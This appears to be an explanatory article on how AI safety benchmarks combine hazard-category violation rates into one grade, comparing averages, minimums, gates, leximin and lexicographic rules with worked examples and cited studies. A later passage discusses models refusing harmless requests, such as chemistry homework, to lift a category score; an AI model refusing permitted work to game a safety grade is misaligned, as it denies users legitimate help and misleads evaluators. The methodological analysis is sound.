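# Worst-category, pass/fail and lexicographic rules for grading AI safety

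## How is one safety grade made from many hazard categories?

An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of test prompts and a procedure for judging a model's replies. The prompts are usually grouped into hazard categories, each covering one kind of harm, such as weapons, self-harm or hate, and the benchmark gives a separate result for each. People deciding whether to buy, release or permit a model often also want one overall grade, because their decision is yes or no. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper describing a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives this as the reason for publishing an overall grade alongside the category grades.

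An overall grade requires a rule for combining the category results. Under a compensatory rule, such as an ordinary average, good results in some categories can offset a bad result in another. Under a noncompensatory rule, at least some bad results cannot be offset. The choice of rule matters most for a model that is safe in nearly every category but dangerous in one.

### From prompt to category grade

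Software first sends each prompt to the model and stores the response. An evaluator then labels the response safe or unsafe. In AILuminate, the evaluator is a group of language models working like a jury, with a small number of human ratings to check and improve it. Its designers tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, so it labels many safe ones unsafe. Labeling errors affect every later figure.

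A category's violation rate is the share of responses in that category that are unsafe. If a model gives six unsafe responses to 100 prompts about weapons, its rate for that category is 6%. AILuminate assumes that any harm belongs to the category of the prompt, but a reply to a prompt about defamation may contain no defamation and still help someone commit a nonviolent crime. A category's rate therefore measures how often a model responds unsafely to one kind of prompt, which is close to, but not the same as, how often it produces one kind of harm.

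Cut-offs turn the rate into a category grade. They may be fixed percentages or multiples of a reference model's rate. For example, if the reference model has a rate of 4% and the tested model has a rate of 6%, the grade depends on the ratio, 1.5. The same 2% rate can therefore earn a good grade in a category where the reference model has a high rate and a poor grade where it has a low one.

A safety score is 100 minus the violation rate, so the worst category has both the highest violation rate and the lowest safety score. For example, violation rates of 6%, 1% and 2% correspond to safety scores of 94, 99 and 98, and the first category is the worst on either scale. Some scales name their grades by risk, from low to high, and on those the "lowest" grade means the highest risk. If cut-offs differ between categories, the category with the worst grade may not have the highest violation rate.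 The examples below assume the same cut-offs for every category, so the worst grade and the highest rate occur in the same category.

### Combining the categories

The earlier steps don't determine how to combine the results, and MLCommons has used two methods. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used the lowest category grade as the overall grade, while AILuminate calculates its grade from all the responses together. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers both mean and worst-case aggregation, but its "worst case" takes the model's lowest score on each test item and then averages those minima. A rule can therefore be strict at one level and let high scores offset low ones at the next.

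Two invented models, P and Q, are enough to pull the main rules apart. Both answer the same 1,000 prompts.

| Hazard category | Prompts | Unsafe responses, P | Violation rate, P | Unsafe responses, Q | Violation rate, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 6 | 6% | 4 | 4% |
| Self-harm | 300 | 3 | 1% | 15 | 5% |
| Hate | 600 | 12 | 2% | 36 | 6% |

The *category average* is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where v is a category's violation rate, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, P gets (6 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 3% and Q gets (4 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5%, so P is graded safer.

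The *pooled rate* is the number of unsafe responses across all categories divided by the total number of responses. It is 21 / 1,000 = 2.1% for P and 55 / 1,000 = 5.5% for Q. This is equivalent to averaging the category rates, weighting each by its category's share of the prompts, here 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Under the *lowest-grade rule*, the overall result is the worst violation rate, max(v₁, v₂, v₃). Models P and Q tie at 6%, although P's worst category is weapons and Q's is hate. *Leximin* refines this rule to break such ties. It compares the models' worst rates, then their second-worst rates, and so on. From worst to best, P's rates are 6%, 2% and 1%, and Q's are 6%, 5% and 4%, so P wins on the second-worst rate.

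A *gate* is a limit, L, that a model must meet in a category regardless of its results in the others. The model passes if v ≤ L and fails otherwise. With a limit of 5% on weapons, P fails and Q passes. If the same limit applies to all three categories, Q also fails, because its v for hate is 6%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme for checking whether the recorded test results of AI agents can be trusted. The scheme has four such checks, and a task must pass all of them. The paper calls this "a gate, not a score".

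A gate alone does not rank the models that pass, so it combines easily with an average. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and eliminating the options that miss it before the main analysis. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses a softer version in which the total is a weighted sum of ten scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but a score of 29.9 or below in any of three critical areas caps it at 30.

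The *lexicographic rule* works like alphabetical order. The evaluator ranks the categories by severity, compares the models on the most severe one, and moves to the next only if they tie. With weapons first, Q's 4% beats P's 6%, so P's much better record on self-harm and hate doesn't count. Leximin, despite its similar name, starts from each model's own worst result, whichever category that is in, rather than from a category fixed in advance.

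So on the same responses, P is the safer model under the category average, the pooled rate and leximin. Q is safer under the lexicographic rule and the weapons gate, and the two tie under the lowest-grade rule.

### The trade-off inside an average

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) give the standard account of compensation in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries. It defines compensability as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some criteria with a large enough advantage on another. In a weighted average, the weights determine how large that advantage must be. If the violation rate in category i rises by one point, a fall of wᵢ / wⱼ points in category j cancels it exactly.

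With equal weights, a one-point gain on hate offsets a one-point loss on weapons. Under the pooled rate in the example above, weapons has a weight of 0.1 and hate 0.6, so a gain of a sixth of a point on hate is enough to offset that loss. This looks more natural when counted in responses, because one fewer unsafe response about hate offsets one more about weapons. But the ratio between points depends on how many prompts the benchmark's designers wrote for each category, and they may have had no view about severity when they wrote them.

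An evaluator who thinks weapons are more serious can give that category more weight. At weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, P gets 5.1% and Q gets 4.3%, so the ranking reverses. If the other two categories share the remaining weight equally, the reversal happens at a weight of two thirds on weapons. With the weight at 0.8, it takes an eight-point fall in the hate rate to offset a one-point rise in the weapons rate. Compensation is still possible but limited, because no rate can fall below zero. If Q eliminated every unsafe response about self-harm and hate, its overall result would improve by 1.1 points, which would offset a rise of less than 1.4 points on weapons. A steeply weighted average can thus come close to a noncompensatory rule, at least for models whose rates are already low.

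The weights are the part of an average that people most often misread. According to the OECD handbook, those who set weights usually mean to express how important each component is, but in a sum the weights work as rates of exchange: they determine how much of a gain in one category offsets a loss in another. Equal weighting is also a choice of weights, and its effect depends on how the designers draw the categories. If they split one category into two, its subject matter counts for more. Two categories that measure nearly the same thing similarly cause double counting, although the handbook warns against cutting a component's weight merely because it correlates with another.

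Adding scores together also makes sense only if the acceptable trade-off between two components does not depend on the level of the others. The handbook gives the counterexample of acidifying pollutants, which damage plants more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. A safety average would also fail this condition if the hazards made one another worse.

An average can hide a low safety score. In *Aggregation methods*, a set of JRC training slides from 2023, Caperna scores three options for being "safe" and "yummy". The first gets 9 for safety and 2 for taste, the second gets 1 and 10, and the third gets 5 and 5. The first two tie for the lead on the arithmetic mean, with 5.5 each against 5.0, even though the second is barely safe. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, gives 4.2, 3.2 and 5.0, so the balanced option leads and the least safe one comes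 last.

The handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution, since it still lets a high score offset a low one but penalizes a low score more heavily as it approaches zero. This penalty is very small when all the category scores are near the top of the scale, even if one violation rate is six times another. P's safety scores of 94, 99 and 98, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 97.00 and a geometric mean of about 96.98. Applying the formula to violation rates would be worse, because a single category with no violations would make the overall result zero, the best possible, whatever the rates in the other categories.

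*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states as a proposition that, under any weighted average with positive weights, one system can have a better average than another and still be worse on the critical dimension. The proof uses two systems scored from 0 to 1. The first scores 0 on the critical dimension, which has weight w, and 1 on all the others, so its average is 1 − w. The second scores b on every dimension, so its average is b. If b is between 0 and 1 − w, the first system has the better average but is worse on the critical dimension.

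The proof shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. If the critical weight is 0.8, the average misorders this pair only if the second system scores below 0.2 on every dimension, and few buyers would want either system. The paper therefore does not reject composite scores. It concludes that an average cannot by itself certify that a system meets a safety limit, though it may rank the systems that do.

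*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. This argument is strongest where one failure can be disastrous, and weaker against averaging results that measure the same thing. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts averages over several datasets that test one characteristic, but objects to averaging across different characteristics because the result doesn't reflect what a particular user cares about.

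Any single number for overall safety assumes that different harms can go on one scale. The lowest-grade rule assumes this too, because finding the worst category means comparing a rate for weapons with a rate for hate. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) denies that its own dimensions of trustworthiness can go on one scale. It draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to argue that each dimension protects something distinct, so strength in one cannot make up for serious failure in another.

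### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between weighted sums and gates is much older than AI benchmarks. Psychologists studied whether people judge an option by adding up the evidence for and against it. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, recounts that linear models, which are weighted sums, had approximated human judgments well in a wide variety of situations, and that evidence for other strategies was rare. Hillel Einhorn had proposed an alternative in 1970, the conjunctive model, in which an option must meet a cut-off on every attribute. This model is an early form of the gate, and a natural way to describe how an employer screens a large pile of applications.

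Decision theorists have studied these rules formally. *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974) surveyed the lexicographic case. In *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, Fishburn (1977) listed noncompensatory preference structures alongside utility theory as a recognised class of evaluation theory. He distinguished evaluation theories, which set out assumptions about what is good or better, from procedures for choosing an option. On that view, a grading rule contains a claim about values before anyone uses the grade to make a decision.

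The same question arises in public statistics, in work on composite indicators. Giuseppe Munda supplied the OECD handbook's material on aggregation, and he and Michela Nardo, one of its main authors, developed a noncompensatory method for ranking countries. The handbook traces compensatory and noncompensatory methods to two voting rules from eighteenth-century France. Borda's rule, which is compensatory, gives points for each place in a ranking. Condorcet's rule, which is noncompensatory, compares candidates two at a time and counts only how many voters prefer each.

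Munda and Nardo's method follows Condorcet. It compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each does better. "Noncompensatory" here means that a large lead on one indicator counts no more than a small one, which is not the protection a safety evaluator usually wants. With equal weights, P would beat Q by two categories to one, even if P's violation rate on weapons were 60%.

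## How does each rule grade a model that fails in one severe category?

Suppose we test three hypothetical models on a benchmark with 1,000 prompts in each of twelve hazard categories, including weapons. Model A responds unsafely to 20% of the weapons prompts but to only 0.2% of the prompts in each other category. Model B responds unsafely to 3% of the prompts in every category, and Model C to 20%. Critics of averages worry about models like Model A, which do very well in almost every category but poorly in the one where a mistake could do the most damage.

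| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category average | 1.85% | 3% | 20% | A, B, C |
| Lowest-grade rule | 20% | 3% | 20% | B, then A and C tied |
| Leximin | 20%, then 0.2% | 3%, then 3% | 20%, then 20% | B, A, C |
| Gate of 5% in every category | Fail | Pass | Fail | Only B passes |
| Lexicographic rule, weapons first | 20%, then 0.2% | 3%, then 3% | 20%, then 20% | B, A, C |

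A's average is (11 × 0.2 + 20) / 12 = 1.85%. Pooling the responses gives each model the same rate as averaging, because the categories are the same size. Out of 12,000 responses, A gives 222 unsafe ones, B gives 360 and C gives 2,400. A's weapons rate would have to rise to 33.8% before its average reached B's 3%. The geometric mean of the safety scores also puts A ahead of B, by 98.0 to 97.0.

Every noncompensatory rule in the table puts B first, because B's worst rate and its weapons rate are both 3%. A and C tie on weapons, so the lexicographic rule ranks them by the next category, where A's 0.2% beats C's 20%. The lowest-grade rule doesn't separate A from C. But nobody doubts that A is safer than C, and the dispute about averaging is over A and B.

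### How much can an average hide?

If K categories have an average violation rate of m, their rates add up to K × m. Since no rate can be negative, no single category can exceed K × m, and it reaches that figure only if all the others are zero. With twelve categories and an average of 1.85%, the maximum is 22.2%, so Model A's 20% is close to the worst possible for its average. With an average of 1%, one category could have a rate of 12%, and with an average of 8.4%, a model could respond unsafely to every weapons prompt.

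The ceiling on a single category's violation rate, for a given average, rises with the number of categories. In a benchmark with 66 equally weighted categories, an average of 1% allows a rate of 66% in one category. If the weights are unequal, the ceiling for category i is m / wᵢ, where m is the weighted average and wᵢ is the category's share of the total weight. The pooled rate weights each category by its share of the prompts, so a category with 2% of the prompts can have a violation rate 50 times the overall rate.

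Model A's rates add up to 22.2 points, so at most four of its twelve categories could be above 5%. To guarantee from the average alone that no category is above 5%, an evaluator would have to require an average of at most 5 / 12, or about 0.42%. That test would reject some models whose categories are all within the 5% limit, including Model B.

A and B are an example of what *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calls "compensatory masking", in which the system with the better weighted average is worse on the critical dimension. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, not AI safety, and reports no experiments. Its algebra also applies to safety grading because it depends only on the weights and scores between 0 and 1. With twelve equal weights, however, the winning system in its proof would be a model that responds unsafely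 to every weapons prompt and no others. Its average violation rate would be 8.3%, so it would beat a model with a 9% rate in every category. A defender of averages could reasonably object that no such model exists.

Less extreme profiles produce the same effect. Suppose one model is worse than its rival by D points on weapons and better by d points in every other category. If weapons has a weight of w, the first model has the better average whenever w × D < (1 − w) × d. With twelve equally weighted categories, this condition becomes D < 11 × d. For A and B, D is 17 and d is 2.8. Since 17 is well below 11 × 2.8 = 30.8, A has the better average.

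Still, the condition requires the model that is worse on weapons to be better in most other categories, and we can't tell from algebra alone how often that happens. If models that are safe on weapons also tend to be safe in the other categories, masking will be rare, and the average and the lowest-grade rule will mostly agree.

### Do real models look like Model A?

In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested small language models that other researchers had trained to be safer, using 68 prompts in each of 66 categories. The training had generally raised overall safety, but all but one of the models still fell short in some category, most of all adult content. This weakness was hard to foresee, because the starting model was not especially unsafe on adult content and the training data on the subject was neither scarce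 nor particularly poor. The one model that was safe enough in every category was less helpful than the starting model, so closing the last gap may reduce helpfulness, which safety grades do not measure.

Commercial models from 2025 had weak categories too. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 of them in ten categories. Software from Aymara, the company behind the study, generated 25 prompts per category meant to provoke a violation and judged the responses. The table shows violation rates for five of the models, converted from the study's safety scores.

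| Model | Average violation rate | Rank on the average | Worst category's violation rate | Rank on the worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.8% | 1 | 54.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 2 | 68.2% | 4, tied |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 4 | 68.2% | 4, tied |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 8 | 59.1% | 2, tied |
| Grok 3 | 31.3% | 13 | 59.1% | 2, tied |

The six models with the best averages all failed in one category, privacy and impersonation, where each gave unsafe responses to more than half of the prompts. They include Claude Haiku 3.5, which came first overall and had a median violation rate of only 2.2% across the ten categories. Ranking models only by their worst category moves Grok 3 from thirteenth place to a tie for second.

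This is weaker evidence for masking than it looks. Model A's weakness is specific to it, whereas all 20 models did badly on privacy and impersonation, with an average violation rate of 75.7%, and a gate at 50% would have failed them all. This may be partly because the policy treats impersonating a public figure as a clear violation, while Contreras acknowledges that developers may see the same response as creative or satirical. The category also had only 22 prompts left after the company discarded those its software had judged inconsistently, so a single response separates 54.5% from 59.1%. No two models differed significantly on the average after correcting for the number of comparisons.

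The study has no separate category for weapons, which it groups under illegal activities with drugs, hacking, terrorism and financial crime. If those five subjects had equal numbers of prompts, a model could give an unsafe response to every prompt about weapons and still have a violation rate of only 20% for the category. The lowest-grade rule would not reveal this either, because it uses only the rate for the whole category.

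A larger Chinese benchmark gives more even results. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 9,415 risky queries in Chinese. Of these, 538 were plain and 8,877 disguised the request, for example by encoding it or hiding it in the first characters of successive lines. Language models labeled the responses, and three experts checked a sample. The overall violation rates were 11.06% for Qwen3.5, 12.91% for MiniMax-M2.5, 23.63% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5.

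The models rank differently across the benchmark's seven categories. On the disguised queries, DeepSeek had the highest violation rate for sexual and vulgar content, at 32.11%, and Kimi had the highest in the other six. A lexicographic rule would therefore rank DeepSeek last if it began with sexual content, and Kimi last if it began with violence and terrorism. The pooled rate and the lowest-grade rule both rank Kimi last.

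Model A looks like an extreme case compared with the models in the three studies. Its worst rate is 10.8 times its average, and the maximum possible with twelve categories is 12 times. Claude Haiku 3.5's worst rate was about 4 times its average. Kimi's was 1.2 times its pooled rate on the disguised queries, so its profile is closer to Model C's. An average can mask a worse-than-average category whenever this ratio is above 1, but the choice between an average and a minimum matters less as a model's rates become more similar across categories.

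### The case for a weighted average

Model A gives 222 unsafe responses and Model B gives 360. If all unsafe responses did equal harm and people sent equal numbers of requests in each category, using A instead of B would prevent 138 harmful responses in every 12,000. Choosing B merely because most of A's failures are in one category would then be hard to justify.

Unsafe responses do not all do equal harm, of course, but an average can allow for this. Let nᵢ be the number of requests in category i that a model receives in use, vᵢ its violation rate on them, and sᵢ the average harm from one unsafe response. If harms add up, the expected harm is

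n₁v₁s₁ + n₂v₂s₂ + n₃v₃s₃ + …

with one term for each category. Dividing by the sum of all the nᵢsᵢ, which is the same for every model, turns this into a weighted average. Each category's weight is its share of that sum. So if the weights are proportional to exposure times severity, the weighted average ranks models by the harm they can be expected to do. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for rating security weaknesses in software that connects AI models to outside tools, uses the same idea, which it calls the standard formulation of risk as likelihood times impact.

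In the example, a modest change of weights reverses the order. If weapons has a weight of w and the other categories share the rest equally, A's average is 0.2 + 19.8w percent. This exceeds B's 3% once w is above 2.8 / 19.8, or about 14.1%, compared with 8.3% under equal weights. B therefore ranks ahead once weapons counts for about 1.8 times as much as each other category, and most people would probably want it to count for far more. On this view, the problem with Model A's grade comes from the equal weights rather than from averaging.

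Low exposure can offset a category's severity. Suppose an unsafe response about weapons does 1,000 times as much harm as one in any other category, but people ask about weapons 1,000 times less often. The two factors cancel, so weapons gets its original weight of 8.3%, and A does less expected harm than B. If weapons requests are only 100 times rarer, the weight is 10 / 21, or about 48%, and A's average rises to 9.6%. Someone who still prefers B in the first case must either think the harm is more than 1,000 times as great or refuse to add the harms together.

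Weighting queries by realistic exposure could also change the ranking of actual models. In Yang and colleagues' results, Kimi had a lower violation rate than DeepSeek on plain queries (1.86% against 3.35%) but a higher one on disguised queries (30.05% against 24.87%). DeepSeek has the lower overall rate because disguised queries make up 94% of the benchmark. Kimi would have the lower overall rate if plain queries made up more than about 78% of the risky requests in actual use. This figure is rough because the two sets of queries differ in form as well as in disguise. A gate or a minimum would need the same correction, since both use rates from the same mix of prompts.

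Evaluators rarely have good measurements of likelihood and severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 166 of the benchmarks it surveys (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses with a yes-or-no outcome, such as harmful or harmless. None of the surveyed benchmarks measures likelihood or severity well enough to support a calibrated estimate of risk. The paper also recommends that designers state whether each step on a severity scale represents an equal increase in harm, a multiplication of harm, or a threshold beyond which the harm is catastrophic.

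That choice can decide the result. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, has a language model rate the potential harm behind each prompt from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harms get 1 to 3, and lethal or catastrophic ones get 7 to 10. Averaging these scores makes ten harms rated 1 count as much as one catastrophe rated 10. If a catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a minor harm, the average gives it far too little weight.

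Severity also varies within a category. Yang and colleagues separately counted the unsafe responses that would be of medium or high practical use to someone intending harm. Averaged over the four models, illegal activities had the lowest violation rate of the seven categories (18.27%) but the highest rate of these more useful responses (13.28%). The figures for violence and terrorism were 20.87% and 7.71%. A lowest-grade rule depends as much as an average does on which rate is used.

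Some newer benchmarks are meant to measure the severity of each response. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores each harmful response on how complete it is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the necessary resources are, and how far it goes beyond public information. A refusal counts as zero in the expected harm. FUSE also reports the severity of harmful responses separately from how often the model refuses, because very different models can have the same expected harm. A model that complies with 10% of requests at a severity of 80 and one that complies with 80% at a severity of 10 both have an expected harm of 8.

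Experts can disagree about the missing weights. In a pilot study for *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, domain experts who gave each response a single harm score agreed poorly. *SciHazard* attributes this to experts differing in how they weighed a detailed but low-risk procedure against a dangerous idea without working details. It therefore scores how executable a response is separately from how much new risk it creates.

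Severity can also depend on who is using the system. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of a misread date, which matters little in a search index but may be critical when it sets a legal filing deadline. Under the paper's method, whoever is responsible for the application must set the weights before seeing the test results. An AI safety benchmark that publishes a single grade for all buyers has no one application to base the weights on.

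### What a weight cannot guarantee

Even well-chosen weights don't cap the violation rate in any one category. Suppose the evaluator gives weapons a weight of 14.5%, which puts B ahead with a weighted average violation rate of 3%, compared with 3.07% for A. If A's developer then eliminates the remaining violations in the other eleven categories, A's average falls to 2.9%. A leads again, even though it still responds unsafely to one in five weapons prompts.

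Giving a category more weight lowers the failure rate a model can have there and still pass, but it raises that limit in other categories because the weights must add up to 1. If the evaluator passes every model with a weighted average of T or less, a model can pass with a rate as high as T / wᵢ in category i. With a pass mark of 3%, weapons would need a weight of 60% to keep its rate within 5%. The other eleven categories would then have weights of about 3.6% each, and a model could pass with a rate of 82% in any one of them. Keeping the rate within 5% in all twelve categories would require lowering the pass mark to the 0.42% that Model B failed to meet.

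Whether anyone should want such a guarantee depends on what they think the grade is for. An evaluator who wants the least expected harm and trusts the weights has no reason to reject a model for a weapons rate of 5.1% if its record elsewhere more than makes up for it. A limit better suits people who would refuse that trade however good the rest of the record, or who can say what rate is tolerable but not how many hateful responses equal one about weapons. The trade may also harm some people to benefit others, since someone injured by a weapon gains nothing when another user receives fewer hateful responses.

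*LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on the harms of language models, suggests zero tolerance as one option for severe failures in critical applications, even if this means not deploying a model until someone has shown it to be safe. For moderate harms that happen regularly, it suggests mitigation and monitoring. The review did not measure how often any of these harms occur, so this is a proposal about priorities and not a finding that zero-tolerance limits work better.

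A rule can also set a limit within the measure of harm, by restricting how far low likelihood can offset severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training models to give safe help instead of simply refusing, uses a language model to grade the harmfulness of responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. A response is graded high if the worst harm it could lead to is severe, or if harm of at least moderate severity is very likely. A middling likelihood therefore does not lower the grade of a potentially severe response, whereas it would if the grader multiplied likelihood by severity. Low likelihood offsets severity only when harm is extremely unlikely, in which case the response counts as negligible.

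Adding up violations is least convincing when one unsafe response is enough to cause harm. A person seeking help with a weapon can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent chance of success equal to the violation rate, the chance of at least one unsafe response in ten attempts would be 89% for Model A and 26% for Model B. Over 100 attempts, it would be practically 100% and 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and a benchmark's rate is an average over different prompts. But an evaluator worried mainly about one persistent user needs a limit far below 5%. Keeping the chance of success over 100 attempts to 1% would require a weapons violation rate of about 0.01%, and both models would fail that limit.

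## What do the lowest-grade and lexicographic rules ignore?

The lowest-grade rule grades a model only on its worst category, so eleven good categories can't make up for one bad one. Models A and C therefore tie at 20%, although A gives 222 unsafe responses and C gives 2,400. If C's developer cut the violation rate to 0.2% in every category except weapons, C's grade wouldn't change. A's developer could let the rate in those same categories rise from 0.2% to 20% without getting a lower grade. All twelve of Model B's categories are at 3%, so improving eleven of them wouldn't raise its grade until the twelfth improved too.

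Named grades produce even more ties. With five grades in twelve categories, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 possible sets of category grades. Only 4¹² = 16,777,216 of these have no bottom grade, so the other 93% all get the bottom overall grade. Only one set earns the top overall grade. Real models aren't spread evenly over the possible sets, but this rule does little to help an evaluator tell weak models from very weak ones.

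*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's software shares components with the agent's, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so grades again crowd at the bottom. Of the 64 possible combinations, 37 get a 0 and 19 get a 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculated each audit's chance of catching and reporting a fault that the agent had missed, using the type of fault that the audit handles worst. For audits with an overall grade of 1, that chance ranged from 0% to 51.6%. These figures come from assumed probabilities, not real audits, but they illustrate how much audits with the same grade can differ. The proposal requires auditors to publish all three grades.

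The same calculation also gives a reason to use the minimum. When Ghanem and Al-Bander put grades and results on a common scale from 0 to 1, the minimum overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 26.6% of the combinations, compared with 92.2% for the mean. The minimum understated it more often, in 23.4% of combinations compared with 4.7% for the mean. The two ranked the audits about equally well.

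Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the minimum by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one kind of independence. This argument only partly applies to hazard categories. It fits an attacker who would accept any harm, but a person who wants to build a weapon gains nothing from a model's weakness on defamation.

### Do the category grades mean the same thing?

The lowest-grade rule works as intended only if "Fair" on hate is as bad as "Fair" on weapons. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that relabeling all three scales in the same way preserves the order their minimum gives, but relabeling only one may not. Splitting or merging a level on a single scale can change an audit's grade even if the audit hasn't changed.

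An average is less fragile in this respect. In the first section, the rates for weapons, self-harm and hate were 6%, 1% and 2% for Model P and 4%, 5% and 6% for Model Q. Suppose the software that judges self-harm responses is too strict and adds four points to every model's rate. The averages rise from 3% and 5% to 4.3% and 6.3%, leaving the gap between the models unchanged. But their worst rates, which were tied at 6%, are now 6% for P and 9% for Q, so the error breaks the tie in P's favor.

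If one test is much harder than the rest, it decides nearly every grade. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, harmful manipulation is the lowest-scoring of four categories for seven of nine providers. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models are worse at resisting manipulation requests or the tests are harsher.

The wording of a judge's instructions can have this kind of uneven effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve versions of the instructions on six models' responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and found that the measured rate of harmful responses changed much more in some categories than in others. The models' ranking by overall rate changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean no change.

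Grading against a reference model removes some of the difference in difficulty between categories. In *AILuminate*, a model gets the lowest grade, Poor, if its violation rate is at least three times the reference model's. That threshold could be 3% on weapons and 60% on privacy. Both grades are relative to one particular model, so they need not correspond to equal harm.

### Splitting and merging categories

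The lowest grade also depends on how the designers divide the subject matter into categories. Suppose two more models, R and S, each answer 100 prompts about firearms and 100 about explosives, and both have a 1% violation rate in every other category.

| Model | Unsafe, firearms | Unsafe, explosives | Worst rate, two categories | Worst rate, one merged category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 6 | 6% | 3% |
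| S | 4 | 4 | 4% | 4% |

S wins if firearms and explosives are separate categories, and R wins if they are combined into a single weapons category. The responses are the same in both cases.

Splitting a category can raise the worst rate but never lower it, because the category's rate is an average of its parts' rates and at least one part must be as bad as the whole. For the same reason, merging categories can lower the worst rate but never raise it. Merging everything into one category would turn the lowest-grade rule into the pooled rate. If each prompt were its own category, a single unsafe response would give a model a worst rate of 100%. A developer who wants a good grade therefore has a reason to favor broad categories, and a critic of the developer has a reason to favor narrow ones.

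The rule does have one advantage over an equally weighted average here. If the designers split a category into two halves with the same violation rate, the average counts that category's subject matter twice, but the worst rate stays the same.

### Repairing the worst category first

Under an equally weighted average, cutting the violation rate by one point improves the grade by the same amount in every category, so a developer who cares about the grade will start where that cut is easiest. Under the lowest-grade rule, the developer must start with the worst category, because only that category counts until its rate falls to that of the second worst. Then both must improve together. This is a good incentive if the worst category is also dangerous, but a poor one if the worst category is defamation and the same effort would prevent many more unsafe responses about self-harm.

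The developer can also lower a violation rate by making the model refuse more. A benchmark that contains only harmful prompts counts every refusal as safe, so a model that refuses all chemistry questions will do well on chemical weapons, even if it also refuses to help students with their homework. Averages reward refusal too, but the lowest-grade rule concentrates the reward in one category. An overall measure of helpfulness may barely reflect excessive refusals there, just as an average can hide violations in one category. If a model refuses half of all harmless requests in one of twelve categories and none in the others, its average refusal rate is only 4.2%.

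Several benchmarks from 2026 check for this. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) separately reports how often an agent takes no action, and cautions that a higher figure means more abstention, not more safety. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used a language model that did not see the safety verdicts to assess whether agents completed their tasks in 2,688 test episodes. It concludes that evaluators should consider safety and usefulness together.

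Extra caution does not always make a model much less useful, though. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) added safety rules to the instructions of three models and then gave them harmless tasks, to check whether the apparent gain in safety came from refusing ordinary requests. Their scores for completing the tasks fell by about 5% on average. The idea that a developer would raise refusals in one category to lift an overall grade is inferred from the arithmetic, and these experiments were not designed to test it.

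### What leximin adds

Leximin breaks the tie between A and C in A's favor because A has the better second-worst rate. Its result depends on how many categories have each grade, so twelve categories with five possible grades give 1,820 different overall results instead of 5.

The rule comes from welfare economics, where it combines the well-being of different people rather than results in different categories. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) derived both leximin and the utilitarian sum from lists of conditions. The decisive difference between the lists is which comparisons of well-being between people they allow. The sum requires us to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, while leximin requires us only to compare their levels of well-being, so that we can say who is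 worse off.

The names Poor, Fair and Good put results in order, but they don't imply that the step from Poor to Fair is as large as the step from Fair to Good. Averaging named grades requires an assumption about the size of those steps, which leximin doesn't need. Violation rates are percentages, so both levels and gains are easy to compare, and the fact that leximin needs less information is a weaker reason to choose it. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought this saving in information was illusory once any comparisons between people were allowed. The argument for leximin then has to be that the worst result deserves priority.

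That priority is absolute. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that leximin follows from a few basic conditions plus one they call extremist. The extremist condition applies when two people disagree about two options, everyone else is equally well off under either option, and one of the two people is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen. The worse-off person's preference then decides, however small their gain and however large the other person's loss.

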